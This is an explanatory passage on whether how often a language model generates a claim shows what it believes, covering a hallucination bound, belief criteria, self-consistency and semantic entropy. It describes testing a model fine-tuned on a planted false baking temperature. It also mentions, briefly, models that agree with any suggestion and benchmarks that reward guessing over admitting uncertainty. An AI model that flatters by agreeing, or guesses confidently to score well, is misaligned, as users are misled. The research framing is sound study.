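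Passing the check doesn't make a concept correct either. "Separate but equal" appears in many US court opinions, but the Supreme Court rejected the doctrine for public schools in 1954. A term by itself can't be true or false, so to find out what a model believes about a doctrine, an investigator needs a statement, such as "US states can still legally segregate their schools."

### Facts that appeared once in training

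A mathematical result explains why a good model of text will sometimes state falsehoods, even if everything it read was true. Kalai and Vempala published it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Leaving out small error terms, it says that

share of outputs with false claims ≥ f₁ / n − miscalibration

Here n is the number of training documents and f₁ is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them. This is the Good-Turing estimate again, applied to the training documents instead of the model's outputs.

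The theorem assumes that each document states at most one fact, that every stated fact is true, and that the documents are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so the training data can't be used to tell which unseen claims are true, and that plausible false claims far outnumber true ones. Calibration here means that if we group claims to which the model gives similar probabilities, each group's total probability in the model matches its total in real text.

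Suppose a model learns from 10,000 notices, each recording where one person had dinner on one day. If 2,000 of them contain a fact that appears in no other notice, the next real notice has about a 20% chance of containing a new fact. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to claims that weren't in its training data. If there are 999 plausible false claims for every true one, and the model can't distinguish true from false, almost all of that 20% goes to false claims.

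In 8,192 samples, the investigator would then find about 1,640 inventions. Most would appear only once, because there are so many possible ones. The few new claims that happen to be true would each appear just as rarely, so frequency couldn't separate them from the inventions. Frequency would help to separate claims that appeared many times in the training text from claims that never appeared there. But the repeated claims are sure to be true only because the theorem assumes that all the training text is true. On the web, popular myths are also repeated many times.

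A model can avoid inventing facts by being badly calibrated. For example, a model that only copied its training notices would never state a falsehood, but it would assign zero probability to true facts it hadn't read. Assistant training, a low temperature and top-p all change the probabilities, so the bound for a base model under ancestral sampling doesn't directly apply to a chatbot. The theorem also doesn't imply errors about facts that appear often, or about arithmetic, where the model can learn a rule.

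In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted trade-off between calibration and avoiding false claims, using simple word-sequence models and small fine-tuned transformers. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, and false claims became more common as that share rose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and reduced false claims by up to 40%. These results support the trade-off, but the data was artificial and much tidier than the web.

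In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to models that answer questions. They argue that false answers persist after assistant training partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the best strategy.

### What would count as belief

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can have beliefs, but we can still say what evidence would support using the word. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models gave the same answer when a question was reworded and whether they accepted what followed from their own answers. It concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

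*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that something inside a model should meet to count as a representation of belief. It should be accurate across a range of claims, though individual beliefs can be false. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't treat a claim and its denial as both true. It should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it when producing answers.

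Generation frequencies are not coherent degrees of belief. A person's confidence in a claim and in its denial should add up to 100%, but the shares of samples containing each need not. Suppose a model writes that the Earth is flat in 0.02% of its texts and that it is round in 0.01%, because flat-Earth theories attract more discussion. Rescaling these shares to add up to 100% and treating them as confidence would make the model two-thirds sure that the Earth is flat.

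A model may also generate a claim more often than it generates the claim's logical consequences. Anyone who believes that a surgeon removed a woman's spleen should be at least as confident that she once had one. Yet a model may write about the operation much more often than it states that she had a spleen.

A model fine-tuned on the planted claim that professionals bake cakes at 450°F may repeat that temperature in many samples. To test whether the model also uses the claim, an investigator could ask it to plan an afternoon's baking, or to explain why a cake baked at 350°F turned out well, without mentioning the claim. If the model sets the oven to 350°F and explains the successful cake without treating it as odd, it has learned to reproduce the claim but doesn't rely on it. The case for calling the claim a belief is much stronger if the model uses 450°F in its plans and reasons from that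 figure.

The investigator should also ask about the claim in several wordings, including some where the correct answer is no, because a model that tends to agree with any suggestion would otherwise seem to believe whatever it was asked about. None of these tests depends on how often the model generates the claim, so a fact that never appeared in a million samples might pass all of them.

### When repeated answers do indicate correctness

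Frequency is still somewhat informative, because when a model answers the same question many times, its most common answer is more likely to be right than a single answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this in a method called self-consistency, which samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

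Semantic entropy applies a similar idea to answers that vary in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, sampled several answers to each question and grouped those that implied one another. The measure is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(m) × log P(m)

where P(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. If nine out of ten answers agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.33. If the answers split into groups of three, three, two and two, it is 1.37, which suggests that the model is guessing.

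Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy that doesn't group answers by meaning. Grouping answers therefore deals with much of the problem of split probability.

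Agreement between samples is informative here because every sample answers the same question. If a model doesn't know a person's birthday, its guesses tend to scatter over many dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

Unprompted samples don't share a question, so a claim competes with every other text the model could write, including recipes and computer programs. Its frequency has two factors:

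P(claim appears) = P(question comes up) × P(this answer | question comes up)

Self-consistency and semantic entropy measure only the second factor. The table shows how much the first can distort a comparison between two hypothetical claims.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in which the question comes up | 5% | 0.01% |
| Share of those that give this answer | 40% | 99% |
| Samples that contain the claim | 2% | about 0.01% |

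Claim A would appear about 200 times in 10,000 samples, even though the model usually gives a different answer when the question comes up. Claim B would appear only about once, far too rarely to show that the model almost always gives that answer when its question comes up.

An investigator can still use unprompted samples to find claims worth checking, then turn each one into a question and ask it repeatedly. The question shouldn't contain the claim, since that could suggest the answer. "At what temperature do professionals bake cakes?" is better than "Do professionals bake cakes at 450°F?"

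High agreement among a model's samples can still mislead. In Jang and colleagues' survey experiment, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repetitions for 57% of the combinations of role and question, although these were matters of opinion. Assistant training can make answers more uniform without making them more accurate, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Semantic entropy can detect scattered guesses but not consistent errors like these.
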